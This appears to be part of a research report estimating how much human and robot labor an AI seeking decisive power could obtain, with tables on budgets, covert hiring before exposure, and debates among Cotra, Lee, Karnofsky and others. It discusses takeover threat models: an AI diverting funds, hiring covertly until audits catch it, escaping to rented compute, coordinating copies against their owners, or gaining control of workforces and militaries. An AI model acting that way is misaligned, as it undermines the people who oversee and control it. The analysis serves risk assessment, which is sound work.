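For covert work, the table uses the leak model's formula, N/(h + pqN), at two leak rates (p). It again assumes an average of one frozen account or similar event a year (h = 1) and that every leak is effective (q = 1). It multiplies the labor by the yield of 0.7 and, for the one-time budget, counts only the one year that the money lasts.

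| Budget | Open, useful worker-years in one year | Covert, total before exposure, p = 1% | Covert, total before exposure, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, once | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $100 million a year | 700 | 64 | 350 |
| $10 billion a year | 2,800 | 68 | 560 |

The covert figures are totals for the whole effort, while the open figures for the two larger budgets are annual. After five years, an open effort with $100 million a year would have accumulated 3,500 useful worker-years, 10 to 55 times the covert total.

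Extra money hardly helps the covert effort. At a leak rate of 1%, raising the budget from $100 million to $10 billion increases the total only from 64 to 68. Even these figures are too high, because the model starts with the full workforce in place. With 4,000 workers and a 1% leak rate, the effort lasts nine days on average, much less time than it would take to hire them.

A covert effort compares better with an open one if its workers have nothing revealing to say. The AI in the earlier example, which diverts $100 million a year to pay for harmless work, would get about 1,000 useful worker-years on average before an audit ended the effort. That is still less than an open effort would produce in two years. The rates of leaks and other events are assumptions, so the covert results are less reliable than the open ones.

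### Changing each input tenfold

To show which inputs deserve more research, the table gives the results, in useful worker-years, of changing one input at a time in the open estimates.

| Change | $100,000, once | $100 million a year | $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 700 | 2,800 |
| Budget 10 times larger, or cost 10 times lower | 7 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Budget 10 times smaller, or cost 10 times higher | 0.07 | 70 | 2,800 |
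| Supply 10 times larger | 0.7 | 700 | 28,000 |
| Supply 10 times smaller | 0.7 | 280 | 280 |
| Direction 10 times larger or smaller | 0.7 | 700 | 2,800 |
| Yield 10 times higher | 7 | 7,000 | 28,000 |
| Yield 10 times lower | 0.07 | 70 | 280 |

With $100,000, the estimate depends only on the budget, the cost and the yield. With $10 billion, the budget and the cost don't affect it, and a better estimate of supply would improve it far more than a better estimate of wages. With the middle budget, the limits set by money and by supply are close together. Ten times that budget would buy only four times the work, because supply caps the hours at 8 million.

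The yield matters for all three budgets, but the tenfold increase is only a mechanical test, since it would mean a yield of 7.

Direction capacity doesn't limit any result in this table because the jobs are separate. For one joint project with a $10 billion budget, a tenfold increase in direction capacity would raise the result from 700 to 2,800, where supply would become the limit. With a $100 million budget, the same increase would add nothing, but a tenfold decrease would cut the result to 70.

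For covert work with $100 million and a leak rate of 1%, making frozen accounts and similar events ten times rarer raises the total only from 64 to 69. A leak rate ten times lower raises it to 350.

### Five common mistakes

Counting profiles as workers makes the supply ceiling far too high. A supply figure that doesn't specify place, skill or weekly hours is a sign of this mistake. If each of the 787,000 profiles that RentAHuman advertises were a full-time worker, supply would no longer limit the largest budget, and the estimate for that budget would rise from 2,800 to 70,000 useful worker-years. View counts are even less informative. The listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected had about 569,000 views and 295 filled places, or about one filled place for every 1,900 views.

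Counting revenue as profit makes the budget too high. You can spot this mistake when an estimate of income has no line for computing, stock or rent. At the rate of its first two weeks, Mona's café in Stockholm would take in about $104,000 a year, slightly more than the smallest reference budget. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the AI's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. The café therefore had no surplus to spend on other labor.

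Dividing a project's entire budget by the hourly wage overstates how much labor it can buy when the work also needs a building. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* gives the rent for Andon Market as $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year. Two full-time workers at $29 an hour would cost $116,000 a year. A budget for wages alone would leave out the rent, which is more than 40% of the combined cost of rent and labor, as well as any stock.

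An estimate that treats every paid hour as finished work leaves out the yield, which is the share of paid hours that are useful. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with a clerk who works for Luna, the AI running the store. An hour into the clerk's shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to remove it. The clerk sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because that would leave the shop floor unattended, but still called Luna a "decent manager". A worker's good sense can save hours that the AI would otherwise waste, but the store still pays wages for hours with no sales.

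The last mistake is to infer a rate from one success. You can spot it when an estimate gives a success rate or a yearly income without the number of attempts. An AI that succeeds one time in 20 will sometimes succeed on its first try, and a first success is much more likely to make the news than a first failure. Some apparent successes are only attempts. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a listing in which an agent sought someone to deliver an item to a person in Barcelona at an exact time. The listing shows that software can request such a delivery, but not that anyone made it.

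## Would that much labor be enough for decisive power?

An AI would have decisive power if it could prevail over governments and all other organized human opposition. The worked estimates gave about 700 useful worker-years a year for $100 million, 2,800 for $10 billion spent on separate jobs at American prices, and 70,000 for a large, open employer in Mexico. Comparing these estimates with the workforces of some large undertakings shows what that much labor could accomplish.

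### Four large workforces

| Undertaking | People | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 129,000 at the peak | Time |
| Three chip plants in Arizona | Over 20,000 to build, 6,000 to run | Skill and machines |
| A large data center in Louisiana | 5,000 to build, 500 to run | Permission, mainly for its power supply |
| British Army | About 73,000 trained full-time soldiers | Permission |

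According to the US Army's official history, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 129,000 people in June 1944, including 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 people who operated the plants. From mid-1942 to mid-1945, the project used very roughly 200,000 worker-years. The Mexican employer could supply that much labor in about three years, while an AI with $100 million a year would need nearly 300 years.

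The government had less time than money, so it spent about $2 billion, at 1940s prices, and built several kinds of plant at once instead of waiting to learn which would work best. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. No private employer could have borrowed that silver, however many workers it had.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is building several plants in Arizona. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department expected the first three to cost more than $65 billion, create over 20,000 construction jobs and employ about 6,000 people once they were running. That is about $11 million for each permanent job. In 2023 TSMC announced a year's delay at the first plant because it couldn't find enough people experienced in installing the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The equipment is scarce too, since only one company,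 ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

Data centers need few people once they are running. When Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana in December 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. An AI with $100 million a year could pay that permanent staff, but a full year's budget would cover only 1% of the construction cost. The site also needed three new gas power plants, which state regulators didn't approve until August 2025.

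The Mexican employer would have nearly as many workers as the British Army has soldiers, but they would be construction helpers, and almost no government would let a private employer arm them. The closest recent example of a private army this size is Russia's Wagner Group. American officials estimated in late 2022 that it had 50,000 people in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. President Putin later said the state had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion rubles, or $1 billion, over a year. That is a tenth of the largest reference budget, but only a government could have let the group recruit from its prisons and take weapons from its armories. Wagner's leader turned the group against the military command in June 2023, but the mutiny ended after about a day.

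### A thousand people or tens of millions

Cotra and Lee use a different standard in their debate, whether AI systems could keep themselves running. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed the milestone of an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and considered it plausible within five to ten years. Cotra and Lee later compared forecasts in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach the milestone within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

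Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree mainly about how far automation could reduce that number. The table starts from 30 million and shows how many people would still be needed if production stayed the same.

| Share of the work automated | People still needed | Yearly cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million | $150 billion |
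| 99% | 300,000 | $30 billion |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | $3 billion |
| 99.997% | About 1,000 | $100 million |

Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with a person doing the rest, and expects companies to then expand production. If machines did 99% of the work and production grew tenfold, the number of people needed would go back up to 3 million. Cotra's thousand people would be enough only if machines did nearly everything, including most of the unexpected tasks.

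Their assumptions about robots explain much of this difference. Cotra thinks poor control holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make existing designs useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have a fine sense of touch that robots lack, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Lee also expects companies to prefer simpler machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, with people carrying parts to them.

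Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them, for instance with bigger knobs. Lee also argues that if an AI population needed only a thousand human bodies, it could probably replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots. On this view, AI would reach the point of needing only a thousand people slightly before it needed nobody.

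Scattered sites are a separate problem because even if a robot does 99% of a job, someone has to be near enough to do the remaining 1%. Besides mines, Lee mentions logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and working in crawl spaces. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people working ordinary weeks, so a thousand people could cover only 200 sites. An AI could fly people between sites or keep spare robots at each, but a breakdown would then stop production for longer. Cotra imagines that general-purpose robots would handle most of these exceptions, leaving people to do the small amount of work that remains, as in today's most automated factories.

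The third disagreement is about unwritten know-how. Lee thinks that if all the workers in the world's chip factories disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra expects companies to have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because AI developers want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee doubts that automation would increase output much, since factories have probably automated the routine tasks already and keep people mainly to fix things. TSMC's trouble finding experienced installers in Arizona supports Lee's point that this knowledge is hard to move, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't learn it.

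An AI could have decisive power without being self-sufficient. Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for driving humanity extinct, because an AI that still needed people would destroy its own support by killing them. An AI that ruled people could keep them working. Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society of willing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. That kind of power depends more on whether people obey than on how few of them the AI needs.

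### Winning with very many copies

Holden Karnofsky's essay in Cold Takes gives the best-known argument that AIs without bodies could win. He supposes that an AI arrives around 2036 that can do anything a person could do remotely, and he calculates how many copies its developer could run. His argument doesn't assume that the AIs are smarter than people.

Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computers that did the training could then provide 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time. This is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for one year. Karnofsky finds that the copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one.

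A population that size could easily direct enough workers. With messages and photographs, one copy can direct seven or eight people, so 300 million could direct more than 2 billion. If each copy earned $10,000 a year after costs, together they would earn $3 trillion, enough to pay for 30 million worker-years at $50 an hour. That is within Lee's range of tens of millions.

The income is the doubtful part of this calculation because it assumes that 300 million additional remote workers could sell their work without driving the price down, although freelance prices already seem to be falling as AI improves. The money would also belong to the AIs' owners. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends much more on whether the AIs could coordinate against their owners without being stopped than on the price of labor.

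The early part of Karnofsky's scenario requires less labor. The AIs need some property where nobody can shut them down, and human allies could own it for them. The AIs then use it to earn money, run more copies of themselves and build equipment. A few hundred workers might be enough to start this, even if they could never win a war. But property that officially belongs to people is still subject to the police and courts, and it becomes harder to overlook as it grows.

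Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run few advanced AIs. A single escaped AI might still be dangerous there, because it could rent a lot of idle computing power and would have few other AIs competing for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would defeat them in a way they might not foresee. In the same way, a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess engine without being able to predict its moves. In their view, such an AI would rely on people for physical work only until it had developed something better.

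An estimate of labor can't refute this argument, because it is based on what people can do with known technology. If a new invention let ten people do the work of a million, the yield would be 100,000 instead of 0.7. But somebody would first have to build and test the invention with existing tools. Cotra thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by directing research into tiny self-copying machines. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. They disagree mostly about how much physical trial and error a superior intelligence could avoid, which no experiment has tested at anything like that level of intelligence.

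### A few people in the right place

The formula counts every useful hour equally, but some people can do far more because of their position. A manager with authority to sign a building contract can set hundreds of people to work in an afternoon. An official can grant a permit that no amount of extra labor would replace.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was one of the many thousands of people who worked on the Manhattan Project. He gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, which no number of hired laborers could have supplied. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. But the Soviet Union still had to build its own industry, and that took a huge workforce. In 1950 the CIA estimated that 330,000 to 460,000 people worked in the Soviet program.

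Cotra argues that if an AI population in the future needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, a small group of willing defectors or people acting under threat could keep it going even if everyone else refused to help. No small group could do this today, because tens of millions of people are involved.

People in key positions are also the hardest to recruit secretly. There are few of them, they already have jobs and reputations to lose, and each would know enough to expose the effort.

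Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, shows that a determined organization can have money and members and still fall far short of decisive power. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $1 billion. More than a thousand members gave up ordinary life to live in its communities, so its full-time workforce was about as large as $100 million a year would buy. Members didn't need wages, and some were trained scientists.

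The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted that the group would survive a final war and then rule Japan. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 people, one of whom died 25 years later, and injured thousands. The Japanese government was never in danger of falling. Police raided the group's buildings two days after the attack and arrested Asahara in May.

Aum's failure is only one case, and an AI might plan better than Asahara did. But it shows that a thousand committed people and a lot of money can produce a terrible crime without bringing their leader closer to controlling a state. Aum also operated for years despite complaints and earlier killings, so the risk of exposure doesn't guarantee that the authorities will act in time.

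### Intelligence is not the same as power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the general case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence (the capability to solve problems) from power (the ability to change one's environment). People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but far more power, because of their tools and institutions. Similarly, a more capable AI gains power only as people connect it to money, machines and decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to focus on what AI systems can control.

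The formula supports this distinction. If the AI spends $10 billion on separate jobs, the supply of workers limits it to 4,000 paid worker-years, so a more capable AI gains only by raising the yield. At a yield of 0.7, the AI gets 2,800 useful worker-years. If a single buyer could ever get all of Forethought's tenfold gain from AI direction, the yield would be 10 and the AI would get 40,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep control of AI systems because unreliable systems are bad for business. That incentive applies to systems that fail visibly, but it gives less protection against an AI that works well until it has a reason not to, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

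An AI seeking power would also have opponents with AI of their own. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so even 70,000 useful worker-years is only one for roughly every 70,000 people of working age. Governments can use the same models to look for unusual payments and plan their response. They can also freeze accounts and close buildings, which no private buyer of labor can do.

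Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among many AIs helps only if most of them stay on the human side. If the AIs that governments relied on joined the attack, the governments' advantage would shrink or disappear. Whether separate AI systems would cooperate in this way matters more to the outcome than any term in the labor formula, because without that cooperation a single AI with a few thousand workers would face the rest of the world.

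Physical work is also slow compared with computing. A developer with enough computers can start a million copies of an AI at once, but Davidson and Hadshar expect that producing millions of robots would take years, even after someone had built a perfect one. If an AI needed new factories, its opponents would have time to respond, but they might not use it if they mistook the factories for ordinary business or wanted the products.

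Finally, the people an AI hires can stop working. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." An AI that depends on paid workers similarly has to keep offering something they want, and they can all leave if they learn that their work serves a purpose they can't accept.

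This protection has limits. One courier who refuses a job delays the AI by an hour or two, and only a refusal by many people at once would stop a large effort. Workers who have never met and do unrelated jobs for different companies would have trouble organizing one. thezvi adds in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people will be needed for the work only until machines can do it.

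### Being given an existing workforce

An AI could avoid most of the limits on buying labor if people put it in charge of an organization that already had workers. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people. If they average half of a full-time job, 1% of their hours is about 10,000 worker-years annually, nearly four times what the largest reference budget bought through separate jobs. Because these workers are already employed and managed, supply and direction would no longer set the limit. The yield would be close to 1 as long as the work resembled the staff's usual work.

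The AI could not use such a workforce for whatever it liked. Store workers know how to stock shelves and serve customers, and they would notice if it told them to do something very different. A board could also dismiss the AI, and managers could ignore it. The closest real example, Luna, had only two employees, and Andon Labs kept the power to overrule it.

But an AI might get past these obstacles gradually. If managers routinely approved its instructions, the power to dismiss it would become mostly formal. Any one company that stopped relying on AI would be at a disadvantage against competitors that still did. The AI would then have gained its power through many ordinary decisions by its owners, without needing to hire anyone secretly.

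Governments could hand over even more, because they control soldiers and police. As long as soldiers are people, an AI would depend on them to obey its orders, and officers could refuse. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage at which every country relies on an entirely automated military. Cotra argues that taking over the world would then be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. Cotra places this stage well past bare self-sufficiency, so the forecast concerns a very different world from that of 2026.

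Estimates of bought labor matter less on this route, since an AI that people trust with a country's army controls it without paying for it. The AI's power is limited by how much authority people are willing to give it and whether they can take that authority back.

### Robots as a substitute

The other way to get around the limit is to use robots. An AI with its own robots would no longer be disembodied, and the robots would not quit or talk to journalists. Cotra and Lee both say they will watch the number and abilities of humanoid robots. Lee also stresses cost and ease of repair, and would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign of having been too skeptical.

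General-purpose language models can now control a simulated humanoid well enough to do some useful tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced ten tasks five times each and kept the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

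OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These failures fit Lee's view that handling objects is the hard part, although a simulation can't show whether the robot's hands or the model's control contributed more to them.

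Results on real robots are also improving. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers, with a 96% success rate.

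DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the robot worked. If 96% is the chance of filling a container correctly, a line that handles 1,000 containers a day would leave about 40 for somebody to fix. Lee expects this kind of arrangement, with a machine doing most of a job and a person nearby to do the rest.

The pace of improvement is the best evidence against Lee's longer forecasts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot-control tests into an index of how likely each system is to beat a common reference system. The best system's odds of doing so rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. On five of the tests, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months.

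A ninefold rise in the odds of beating another system doesn't mean nine times as much useful work. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace continued another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, at about $12 each. At that price, it would cost less than a person paid $50 an hour only on tasks that take the person more than about 15 minutes.

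Production is also growing quickly, but counts vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts of humanoids, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. The highest figure, more than 40,000 for China, comes from another Chinese industry report, cited in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

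Few of these robots do the kind of physical work an AI would want to buy. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of shipments. Another 19% went to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. About 4,000 of the 22,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses.

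Suppose each robot runs 6,000 hours a year, about 16 hours a day, at half a person's speed. It would then do 1.5 worker-years of work a year. On these generous assumptions, the 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses would supply 6,000 worker-years, about twice the 2,800 useful worker-years in the largest estimate for separate jobs. The 40,000 robots in the highest count would supply 60,000. To get any of this labor, an AI would have to buy the robots, be given control of them or break into the systems that run them.

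Buying a robot would cost about as much as hiring a person for a year. Davidson and Hadshar use $100,000 as a typical price for a humanoid, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000. At that price, $100 million would buy 1,000 robots. $10 billion would buy 100,000, but Morgan Stanley expects China to ship only 50,000 in 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Robots would be far cheaper than people if they lasted five years, but not if they spent most of their time waiting for repairs, which would also require human mechanics.

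Cotra's milestone requires millions of robots. If yearly production started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, cumulative production would pass a million in 2030. If it quadrupled every year, as it did in the year to mid-2026 going by the count of 22,000, cumulative production would pass a million in 2028. The later date seems more likely, because quadrupling gets harder as production grows and customers have to find uses for the robots.

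Robots could eventually build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar start with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night at twice a typical worker's productivity. At that rate, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen the payback time to between one and two years, but free planning by AI would shorten it again, so they estimate that such robots could double in number in about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

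An AI that started with 1,000 robots would need ten doublings to reach a million, which would take ten years at one doubling a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as their number grows, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings. If it doubled after every three, the AI would have a million robots in about five and a half years. This calculation assumes robots that can do every step of their own production, which none can do yet.

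Governments could interfere with this growth at many points. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Since nearly all humanoids come from China, a ban would leave American buyers with very few until other manufacturers expanded. An AI working for a government or a large company might get around the ban by having its owner build factories, but one working secretly would have to explain why it wanted thousands of robots.

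Models also behave less reliably when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always acted well when the situation was only described in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to normal use. But the results suggest that a model that plans well in writing may still waste or ruin a good deal of work when it controls a robot.

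Forecasts about robots have a poor record, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show. In 1983 an analyst told Time magazine that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have one by 2020. The tests of late 2026 are much stronger evidence than those forecasters had, but those tests measure success at single tasks. Lee's question of how long a robot can work before a person has to repair it remains unanswered.
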